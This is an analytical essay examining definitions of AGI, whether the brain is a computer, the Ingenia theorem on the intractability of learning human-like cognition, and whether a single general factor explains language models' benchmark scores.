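Goldfeder and colleagues want a goal for AI to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they find that the usual definitions of AGI fall short. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, and a scale is not defective just because nothing can reach its top. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definitions by Hassabis, Chollet, and Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because a definition based on human abilities is not truly general, though a change of name would meet that objection.

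Goldfeder and colleagues consider AGI incoherent and propose replacing it with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They propose to measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. SAI is a more ambitious goal than AGI as most people define it, since matching people would not be enough, so their critique should not reassure people who worry about AGI.

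The paper's summary limits the human tasks to "anything important", but its formal definition drops this limit and applies a usefulness requirement only to tasks beyond human ability. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they define neither usefulness nor importance. They mention economic value and social agreement as options and leave the choice to others.

Nobody can calculate a system's overall speed of learning without deciding how much each task counts. If one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and nursing in a year, while another learns each in a month, which one adapts faster depends on how much each job counts. Chollet's definition requires the same decision, but it includes a function that assigns a value to each task, so anyone who uses it has to write the values down. "Important" is therefore no clearer than "general", though it is more likely to make people ask who decided what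 was important.

Speed is also easier to inflate than Chollet's measure, which takes prior knowledge and practice into account. A company could make its system learn faster by adding computer chips or by training it beforehand on similar tasks. However, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that when Chollet's definition is put into use, a benchmark made of one type of puzzle may measure only talent for that type of puzzle. A test of SAI could have the same problem, since somebody would have to choose its tasks.

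### The case against a single goal

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, objects to organising the field around AGI. Its argument does not depend on whether human intelligence is general. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, including the illusion that people who use the same word share a goal. For example, OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at valuable work, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

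Another trap is "generality debt", relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by generality, including the range of tasks a system can do, the range of data it accepts and its success on data it has not seen. A developer who promises generality without saying which of these they mean gives testers little to check, and a product that supposedly does anything has no normal operating conditions to test it under.

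They recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and giving a larger say to other disciplines and to the people AI affects. They concede that they cannot rule out that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps. But they think people want AGI as a goal largely because it offers one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. The same objection applies to SAI, because Goldfeder and colleagues propose it as the field's guiding idea.

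If researchers insist on an overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and almost every AI company already claims to pursue it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a stronger case for specific goals, but researchers might still reach many of those goals with one general method. Goldblum and colleagues describe how engineers replaced separate tools for images, speech and language with one type of neural network, the transformer.

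### Where the predictions differ

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about terminology. LeCun told Manyika that machines will without question become as intelligent as humans in all domains. He called the rest "a question of vocabulary" and said he disagreed with the word "general". A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* pointed out that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI. They would also come close to meeting Hassabis's definition, which requires a system to have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including those of the greatest scientists and artists.

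The two do disagree about how to build such a machine. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that in January 2026 Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. LeCun said large language models would never achieve it. He wants to replace them with "world models", which learn from video and other data about the physical world to predict the consequences of actions. Neither forecast depends on whether human intelligence counts as general.

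LeCun argues that a language model's errors accumulate as it writes, and Goldfeder and colleagues repeat the argument. If each word or word fragment has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n in a row are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 pieces and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. The second assumption does not hold for a model that tests and corrects its work. GPT-6 Astra worked for hours on the Napoleonic cipher and still produced readable French.

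LeCun also said in February 2026 that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions. Astra did so later that year, using models it built of the ARC-AGI-3 games. LeCun might answer that Astra is no longer a pure language model, since he already says this of systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best. But if the prediction covers only pure language models, it could be true and human-level AI could still arrive just as soon.

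LeCun's claim about the physical world is easier to test. He pointed out that no robot could yet do what a cat can do, and predicted that training on text would not change this. GPT-6.2 Astra's successes with a simulated humanoid show that a model built around language can control a body to some extent. A real robot working in unfamiliar homes would be a better test.

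## Whether the brain is a computer and whether cognition can be rebuilt

Hassabis defended the generality of human intelligence by calling the brain approximately a Turing machine. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the brain is a computer. Some researchers who think cognition is a form of computation still deny that anyone could rebuild it on a machine, and in 2024 a group of them published what they described as a mathematical proof of this.

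### The missing program

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *Brains as computers* (2022), defines a computer as a programmable machine, whether electronic, analog or quantum. Anyone who says the brain is literally a computer therefore has to explain what its program is and who writes it. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, a dualist who believed the mind is separate from the brain, thought the mind programs the brain.

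Few neuroscientists are dualists today. They may say instead that the brain programs itself when it learns, or that evolution programmed it, but Brette regards both statements as metaphors. A programmer writes instructions that a machine carries out, and can replace them without changing the machine. Learning changes the machine itself, because it changes the connections between neurons. The contrast isn't perfect, because operators programmed ENIAC, a 1940s computer, by moving cables, though they followed a plan and nobody has such a plan for the brain.

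Brette also finds computer terms hard to translate into biology. Neuroscientists say that the brain "computes" where a sound comes from. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left, and some neurons fire more or less often depending on the delay. It is hard to say exactly what "computes" adds to this description.

Computing terms appeal to neuroscientists because they seem to connect the workings of cells with the mind. However, words such as "memory", "calculation" and "information" described minds before they described machines. Someone who explains human memory by comparing it to a computer's memory may only be applying the word to what it first described.

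But a borrowed word can acquire an exact meaning. A computer's memory is a set of physical states that the machine can write and later read, and an engineer can count and locate them. The claim that the brain stores a phone number this way could be false, so it is more than a figure of speech. Brette's objection works better against writers who use such words without choosing between the technical and everyday meanings.

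Brette's earlier article, *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), made a similar case against the word "coding". Neuroscientists say that a neuron codes for a property, such as the angle of a line, if its firing rate varies with that property. Suppose a neuron fires 40 times a second when an animal sees a vertical line and 10 times when it sees a horizontal one. An experimenter who keeps the brightness constant can work out the angle from the firing rate. But if the rate also depends on brightness, outside the laboratory a rate of 10 might mean a horizontal line or a faint vertical one. The experimenter also knows which lines the animal saw, whereas the rest of the brain receives only the firing.

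Defenders of the word can answer that many neurons together may distinguish cases that one neuron cannot, and that the signals need not mean anything to the cells receiving them, as long as those cells produce the right movement. The second reply is close to Brette's own view that firing is better described as an action that affects other cells than as a message about the world. Brette adds that an animal's movements constantly change what it senses, so the brain does not simply wait for messages from the world.

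### Two definitions of a computer

Richards and Lillicrap (2022) argue in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* that the two sides mean different things by "computer". In computer science, an algorithm is a finite recipe that someone can follow mechanically, such as long division, and a computable function is one whose values an algorithm can work out. If a computer were any physical object that works out a computable function, nearly everything would be a computer. A thrown ball would count, because it traces a parabola, and anyone who needed to plot one could throw a ball and track it.

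Richards and Lillicrap observe that computer scientists usually reserve the word "computer" for machinery that could in theory compute every computable function. This definition excludes a ball but includes computers made from DNA, even though they work nothing like a laptop.

According to Richards and Lillicrap, brains also meet this definition and so are literally computers. Given pencil, paper, and enough time and energy, a person could carry out any program that a laptop can run. Mathematicians have also proved that artificial neural networks can in theory compute any computable function, and networks of real neurons are probably at least as capable.

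Outside computer science, "computer" usually means an electronic device that carries out a stored program one step at a time. Brains do many things at once, spread their representations over large numbers of cells, and control a body that acts on its surroundings. In this sense, brains are not computers and do not much resemble them. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that the disagreement is about the meaning of a word and that researchers should stop debating it.

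This does not fully answer Brette's objection. His definition of a computer covers analog and quantum computers, not only laptops. It also overlaps a lot with their definition, because a machine that can compute any function needs instructions that specify which one to compute, and those instructions are a program.

When a person follows written instructions with pencil and paper, the instructions are the program and whoever wrote them is the programmer. Richards and Lillicrap can therefore point to a literal case of programming a person. But the person in their example is following instructions deliberately. An accountant who applies tax rules line by line may recognise a colleague's face in an entirely different way. When neuroscientists say that the brain computes the location of a sound, they are making a claim about what happens in the listener's neurons, and the listener's ability to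 do long division is not evidence for that claim.

The argument from artificial networks is more relevant to neurons, but it concerns what could be computed with unlimited time and memory, a standard that an ordinary phone also meets. The definition may make "the brain is a computer" true, but it does not explain how brains work or what they are especially good at.

Richards and Lillicrap also defend the computer-science definition by pointing to its results. They report that theories of data compression have helped neuroscientists understand how the brain represents what it sees, and that methods for training machines by reward have helped them understand why it replays memories. These results are good reasons to build computational models of the brain but weaker evidence that the brain itself computes, since astronomers calculate planetary orbits without supposing that planets solve equations.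 *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley*, a post about the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), likewise accepts computational modelling as legitimate science but calls it problematic to go on to say that neural systems literally compute.

Some philosophers object that the physical facts alone do not determine what a system computes. For example, a circuit might output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. If engineers let a high voltage stand for 1 and a low one for 0, the circuit performs logical "and". If they swap the labels, the same circuit performs "or". Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that computation is therefore a description an observer applies to a system. Their opponents, the mechanistic computationalists, say that computation is a real property of certain mechanisms and depends on how their parts are organised. Bishop and Nasuto answer that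 somebody still has to choose where the mechanism ends and which of its states to tell apart.

Their main concern is consciousness, which they think depends on the physical processes of living things rather than on abstract computation. The argument matters much less for what machines can do, because swapping the labels on a circuit does not change its voltages. A robot that can open a door will open it whatever observers think it is computing.

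### Simpler minds and wiser computers

Baria and Cross focus on how the public understands the computational metaphor. They argue that the ideas of the brain as a computer and the computer as a brain get mixed together, making the mind seem less complex than it is and the computer seem wiser than it is.

Baria and Cross quote Earl MacCormac, who considered in 1984 what might happen if people said that computers have "beliefs". A computer's belief is only a disposition to act in a certain way, so people might come to think that human belief is nothing more. They also quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained the following year that writers on computer-assisted learning had reduced education to something like training conditioned reflexes. Baria and Cross suggest that computers seem wise to people who treat mathematical ability as a sign of superior intellect, because the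 machines are good at arithmetic. They also cite studies in which people trusted AI enough to put themselves in danger.

Baria and Cross's most detailed example comes from Stanford Medical Center, which in 2020 gave some administrators access to COVID-19 vaccines before front-line workers. When the workers protested, administrators blamed an "algorithm". Many people took this to mean machine learning, but it was a fairly simple formula designed by a few people. Protesters shouted obscenities about the algorithm, and Baria and Cross wonder whether the protesters would have directed their anger at the administrators instead if the hospital had called it a "formula".

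Nobody has tested that, and Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording in articles about AI hardly changed readers' opinions. The word "algorithm" also doesn't compare anything to a brain, so the incident may show more about how officials avoid blame than about the computational metaphor. MacCormac and Dijkstra describe the metaphor's effects more directly, but they give their own impressions and did not measure what people think.

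Even so, a scientist who tells the public that the brain is literally a computer should at least add that, by Richards and Lillicrap's definition, a person's ability to follow written instructions is enough to make the brain a computer.

### Computationalism without makeism

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation or can be understood as one. They reject what they call makeism, the further belief that engineers can rebuild cognition on a computer and that doing so would explain it. Some makeists also believe that nobody can explain cognition without rebuilding it. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij quote the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who wrote that the only way to be sure of understanding a mechanism is to replicate it in a different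 medium.

Rebuilding something may not explain how the original works. European potters and alchemists spent centuries trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain, a history that Guest and colleagues use as a case study in reverse engineering. One result was bone china, which Josiah Spode developed in England in 1794 using ash from cattle bones. It is whiter and more translucent than other porcelain, but one cannot learn from its recipe how potters in China made theirs. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that several algorithms can sort the same list, so someone who sees only the sorted list cannot tell which algorithm produced it. Similarly, a machine that talked exactly like a person might do so by a different method.

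Computationalists can learn about the mind without building one. For instance, a psychologist might propose that people plan their errands by comparing every possible order. Thirty errands can be ordered in more than 10³² ways, so no brain could compare them all, and the psychologist would have to revise the theory. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend using the mathematics of computer science in this way, to rule out explanations that would require more computation than a brain can do.

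*The New Associationism* (2026) defends a more direct use of AI in psychology. It accepts that AI systems differ greatly from people, especially in using learning methods with no known counterpart in biology, but asks what they would teach us about human learning if they still turned out to be useful models of it. A model can be useful without being a replica, and this project does not require rebuilding a whole mind. Van Rooij and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think existing AI systems are "decoys" that distort our picture of cognition, and their main argument for this is the proof.

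### The problem facing Dr. Ingenia

The proof is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia has unlimited access to error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that a suitable program exists, so Ingenia only has to find it, or one that is good enough.

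They call this task AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour is another string of digits. Examples come from a distribution D, which determines how often each pairing of a situation with a behaviour turns up. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that people might display in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which:

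Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. If people might display 4 of 16 possible behaviours, this fraction is 25%.

The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which A has to beat chance. It can shrink as the descriptions of situations get longer, but no faster than some power of n. If the margin is 1/n and each situation takes 1,000 digits to describe, A needs to behave like a person only 25.1% of the time. Ingenia can also fail on some attempts, as long as the probability of success shrinks no faster than some power of n.

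Van Rooij and colleagues set this low standard on purpose. They reason that if even a barely human-like program is too hard to find, a convincing one must be at least as hard to find.

### The proof and what "intractable" means

Their Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method can solve every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. A computer twice as fast could only increase n to 101 in the same time.

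Proving directly that no fast method exists for a problem is usually very difficult, so computer scientists instead show that a fast method for it would also solve another problem they already consider intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, each example consists of a string of n digits and one further digit. The solver knows that either some short, fast program predicts the further digit perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and must say which. This is hard, even though the two possibilities are so different, because the digits may look random to anyone who hasn't found the right program, and there are far too many programs to try one by one.

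Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could relabel the strings as "situations" and the further digits as "behaviours", run the method several times, and test each resulting program on new examples. If a perfect predictor existed, at least one program would almost certainly beat chance. If no short program could beat chance, the tests would show that. This procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem has no fast solution, a fast method for AI-by-Learning cannot exist.

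Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that existing systems are wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This makes their claim hard to refute, because they can treat any evidence of likeness as evidence of poor testing.

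They also deny that engineers could build a mind piece by piece. Feasibly making all the pieces and joining them would solve a problem that is intractable according to the theorem. But this argument would show only that making at least one of the pieces, or joining them, is infeasible. Engineers might still be able to make many of the pieces.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap between the problem that van Rooij and colleagues describe and the one they prove intractable. They describe D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution from which a computer can quickly generate examples. This generality is necessary because the proof applies the learning method to examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The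 proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution. A fast method could still learn human behaviour but fail on Perfect-vs-Chance without contradicting the theorem.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. The rest of the proof would stay the same, so it would show that machines cannot feasibly learn to label these photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would also show that machines cannot learn the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

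A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter, just as one learner could predict every simple rule for the café but not all 16 rules. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of the game, which excludes most conceivable distributions of moves.

The theorem applies to children as much as to machines. No child could learn every distribution a computer can generate, but children still learn to behave like people, because doing so does not require learning all the other distributions.

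Van Rooij has suggested that the proof's restriction to distributions from which a computer can quickly generate examples matters. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is too weak. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but scramble their input so thoroughly that a learner cannot work out the pattern. These functions meet the restriction, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is like them.

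One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, including a scrambling function, so human behaviour does contain unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down their working, the task may be much easier for a learner that sees the working. If they use a secret key that the learner never sees, the learner will fail, but so would any human who had not seen the key, so this failure would not make a machine less human-like.

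A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and deal with inductive biases, the built-in preferences that lead a learner to favour some patterns over others. Machines learned to label photographs partly because engineers gave them a design suited to images. Guerzhoy doesn't consider the handling of inductive biases a separate error in the 2024 proof, but a proof about human behaviour would have to show that no feasible learner has biases suited to that behaviour. An account in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij states the theorem more cautiously than the paper's summary does. It says that learning a model of human cognition from examples is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and a design suited to the data is one such assumption.

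The theorem's low standard is also a problem for van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet it. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply in a conversation, so a language model that answers questions in ordinary English says things a person might have said far more often than chance would predict. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, so today's conversations cannot refute it, but that would not defend their claim about existing systems.

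Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn to behave like people, and does not claim to have shown that they can. Arguments of this kind, Guerzhoy writes, assume that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but infeasible to find. Guerzhoy describes the assumption as widely believed but unproven, and thinks it creates a difficulty for anyone who believes that people are purely physical. If no physical process could feasibly produce a speaker of human language, then the appearance of people on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy argues that it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept this.

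This is a strong reply to the claim, in the summary of van Rooij and colleagues' paper, that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". It is weaker against the theorem, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour and had billions of years and a whole planet to work with.

### Machines that need not resemble people

If Brette is right, we can't use the claim that brains are computers to argue that computers can do whatever brains do. Engineers would also have no brain program to copy. But a machine can do a person's job without copying the person. Alarm clocks replaced knocker-uppers, who were paid to wake workers in the morning, and clockmakers didn't need to learn how a knocker-upper's brain worked.

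Richards and Lillicrap's position is only slightly more encouraging to engineers. If the brain works by computing computable functions, a computer could in theory compute the same ones. But this does not show how to write the program or how long it would take to run, and it does not provide forecasters with a common unit for comparing the speeds of brains and computers.

Baria and Cross's argument would give companies a reason to describe their products differently and users a reason to be more careful about what they entrust to those products. It would not make any machine less capable, but people could still trust a capable machine more than they should.

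Even if the Ingenia Theorem applied to human behaviour, it would limit only how closely machines can imitate people. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or -level" cognition, but AI-by-Learning measures only how human-like a machine's behaviour is. A winning chess move that no human would play counts as a failure under their formula. A machine could therefore outperform everyone at chess, programming or drug design and still not solve Ingenia's problem.

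Guest's later paper *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) contains examples of machines that are useful without being human-like. Guest rates a calculator as better at arithmetic than an adult without one. Guest also describes how digital computers displaced human computers, such as the women who did calculations for NASA, although the machines matched them in quantity and not in quality. Guest considers displacement harmful, and it evidently does not require a machine that thinks like the people it displaces.

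Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because intelligence belongs to complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. On their view, nobody will be able to build models that think and act successfully in open-ended environments, where past patterns are not a reliable guide to the future. If they are right, the limit applies to what machines can do and not just to how human they seem, so machines should do badly at running a business or negotiating a treaty.

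But people don't have exact models of such environments either, and they often manage well enough. To show that machines cannot do the same, one would have to identify something that people use to cope and machines cannot have. Much valuable work also takes place in more predictable settings. For example, writing a mathematical proof does not require a model of an open-ended world, and other mathematicians can check the result.

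Landgrebe and Smith distrust high benchmark scores, partly because the questions may have been in the models' training data. Prior exposure can't explain how GPT-6 Astra deciphered the letter to Napoleon's marshal, because the model had to work out most of the letter itself.

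## Whether one general ability explains AI test scores

Some researchers have investigated whether a single ability explains AI models' scores by using the method Spearman used with schoolchildren. They compared many language models on the same tests to see which scores rise and fall together.

### Models as test-takers

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) collected scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They began with 3,862 models, removed those that looked like slight variations of others, and kept 591. The scores came from 12 tests covering mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist subjects such as medicine and ethics.

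All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, whereas tests of people typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the AI models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected the tests to form four groups matching human abilities, but the statistical model with those groups failed. They found only one group beneath the general factor, which combined reading and specialist knowledge.

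The correlations may be higher for models than for people partly because the tests are different. Models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and scores on long tests contain less random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger common factor.

Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". Gignac defines intelligence in terms of novel problems, but models may have learned in training how to answer familiar kinds of question. In that case, their scores would measure achievement, like a pupil's marks after years of lessons. Krakauer reads the paper as deciding in favour of achievement, but Ilić and Gignac wrote that the question "remains to be determined". Correlations alone are not enough to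 settle it, because achievement could also produce them, as when well-taught pupils do better in every subject.

Other studies differ on the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found one, which accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper attributes this result partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

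The ADeLe Team, whose members have built a rival method of testing AI, blames such disagreements on narrow sets of tests and a changing population of models. Factor analysis detects only abilities that vary among the test-takers, so it misses any ability that every model has or that every model lacks. Similarly, in a survey of cars that all had four wheels, wheels would not contribute to any factor, even though every car depends on them.

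### How progress creates a common factor

Models improve quickly, and this can produce a common factor by itself. Suppose that researchers test two old models and two new ones.

| Model | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 20 | 40 |
| Old model B | 40 | 20 |
| New model C | 70 | 90 |
| New model D | 90 | 70 |

Within each generation, the model with the higher reading score has the lower mathematics score, so the correlation between the two scores is −1. Across all four models, the correlation is about 0.72, because each new model outscores each old one on both tests. The first principal component captures 86% of the variation. But the scores would be the same if the developers of the new models had improved reading and mathematics by completely separate means.

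Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a similar warning about its own data. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median correlation of 0.73 between the models' rankings. But some benchmarks include models released years apart, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

Krakauer measured how much of the common factor comes from progress. The main analysis used five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, and nineteen models had scores on all five. The first component captured 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component still captured 77% of the remaining variation, and all ten correlations between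 benchmarks stayed positive. Progress had inflated the common factor, but models that did well for their time on one benchmark still tended to do well for their time on the others.

Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a decline. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component explained at least 64% of the variation in about one shuffle in twenty, and this would happen more often with four models. The 64% could therefore reflect a weaker factor, an unchanged one or none at all.

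A comparison of two groups of seven models on five benchmarks shows a smaller drop, from 92% to 77%. One possible reason is specialisation. Another is that models were approaching full marks on some of the benchmarks, so the remaining differences between their scores were mostly due to chance, which would lower the correlations even if nothing else had changed. Krakauer found no statistically significant second factor in any period with enough models to test.

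Krakauer's evidence that models trade one skill for another is weaker still. After subtracting the common component from the scores on the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. If the remainders on the five benchmarks are equally variable, their average correlation must be about −1/4, whether or not the models trade one skill for another.

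### Size as a common cause

Models released on the same day can differ greatly in size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In Ilić and Gignac's sample, larger models tended to score higher on general ability (a correlation of 0.54), although the gains were smaller above about 10 billion parameters.

Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Kearns concludes that the general factor is a stand-in for size and calls it illusory. But 0.48 is about as high as the usual figure for people, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

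In Kearns's first analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. When Kearns rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and the limit of 100%, the analysis produced two large factors and a smaller one instead. This happened whether or not the analysis included model size, so the rescaling seems to have caused the change. The general factor may not have disappeared, because Kearns's method allows the new factors to correlate. If they do, a general factor could explain the correlations, as one did for Thurstone's separate abilities.

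Even a factor that matched model size perfectly would still reflect a real property. Engineers can change a model's size, and increasing it may improve many skills at once, much as greater height gives people both a longer reach and a longer stride. Size would then explain why the scores correlate, though it is not itself an ability.

### One deep ability or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it compares to an IQ test. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It predicts each score as:

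score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and an α of 2, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 89%. The method finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. Because different benchmarks have been run on some of the same models, it can compare two models that have never taken the same test.

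Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" cannot fully capture what a model can do. They use one because it is simple and works fairly well. Their index explained 85% of the variation in the length of tasks models could complete, on a logarithmic scale, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. An index can predict results well without causing them. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own field.

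Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns that a single number would miss. The first principal component captured about half the variation in the scores, and every benchmark that contributed much to it had a positive weight. The second component was only borderline significant. It gave high scores to models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues' index similarly underestimated Claude models on a programming benchmark and overestimated several of them on one that uses images.

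The article offers two explanations for the dominant first component. The "deep" reading is that one underlying ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. The "contingent" reading is that models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want all of them.

Both readings predict that benchmark scores will rise together. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It also notes that developers are spending heavily on industry-specific training material, which would be less necessary if every improvement carried over to other tasks automatically. But such training might also help with other work, so the spending does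 not rule out a deep ability.

Krakauer's adjustment for release dates cannot distinguish between the two readings, because two companies may release models in the same week after spending very different amounts. The company that spent more can pay for better training in law, chemistry and programming, and its model will then be ahead in all three even if progress in one does not help the others.

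The readings lead to different predictions about untried tasks. If the deep reading is right, GPT-6.2 Astra's success at puzzle games is some evidence that it would be good at nursing, but if the contingent reading is right, it is evidence only if OpenAI has also trained Astra for nursing. Even if the contingent reading is right, Epoch AI expects that developers could keep improving their models across the board for as long as they could afford the data and computing power.

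### Human tests in machines

Hendrycks and colleagues compare models with an educated adult instead of with one another. The table breaks down the AGI scores of GPT-4 (27%) and GPT-5 (57%) by domain, each worth up to 10 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
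| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model could store new long-term memories. Comparing the models with people reveals this weakness, provided that the tests measure the same thing in both. It would not have shown up in a comparison between the two models, because they share it.

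Some tests do not measure the same ability in a language model as in a person. One working-memory task asks the test-taker to add a number to a short list and then reverse it. A person who hears the list has to remember it, but a language model can refer back to it in its input. A speed test asks the test-taker to say "hello" immediately after reading a sentence. A person's delay depends on their nerves and muscles, while a model's depends partly on the computers running it, so the same model could score higher on a faster machine.

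Kearns doubts that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, on which the score is based, applies to machines. Unlike people, models have a parameter count that predicts their results, and they train on vast collections of text that may include the test. Ilić and Gignac's failure to find the four human groupings supports this doubt. The problem is serious for anyone who takes "7 out of 10 for reasoning" to measure a human-like faculty, but smaller for anyone who uses the ten domains as a checklist of what an educated adult can do.

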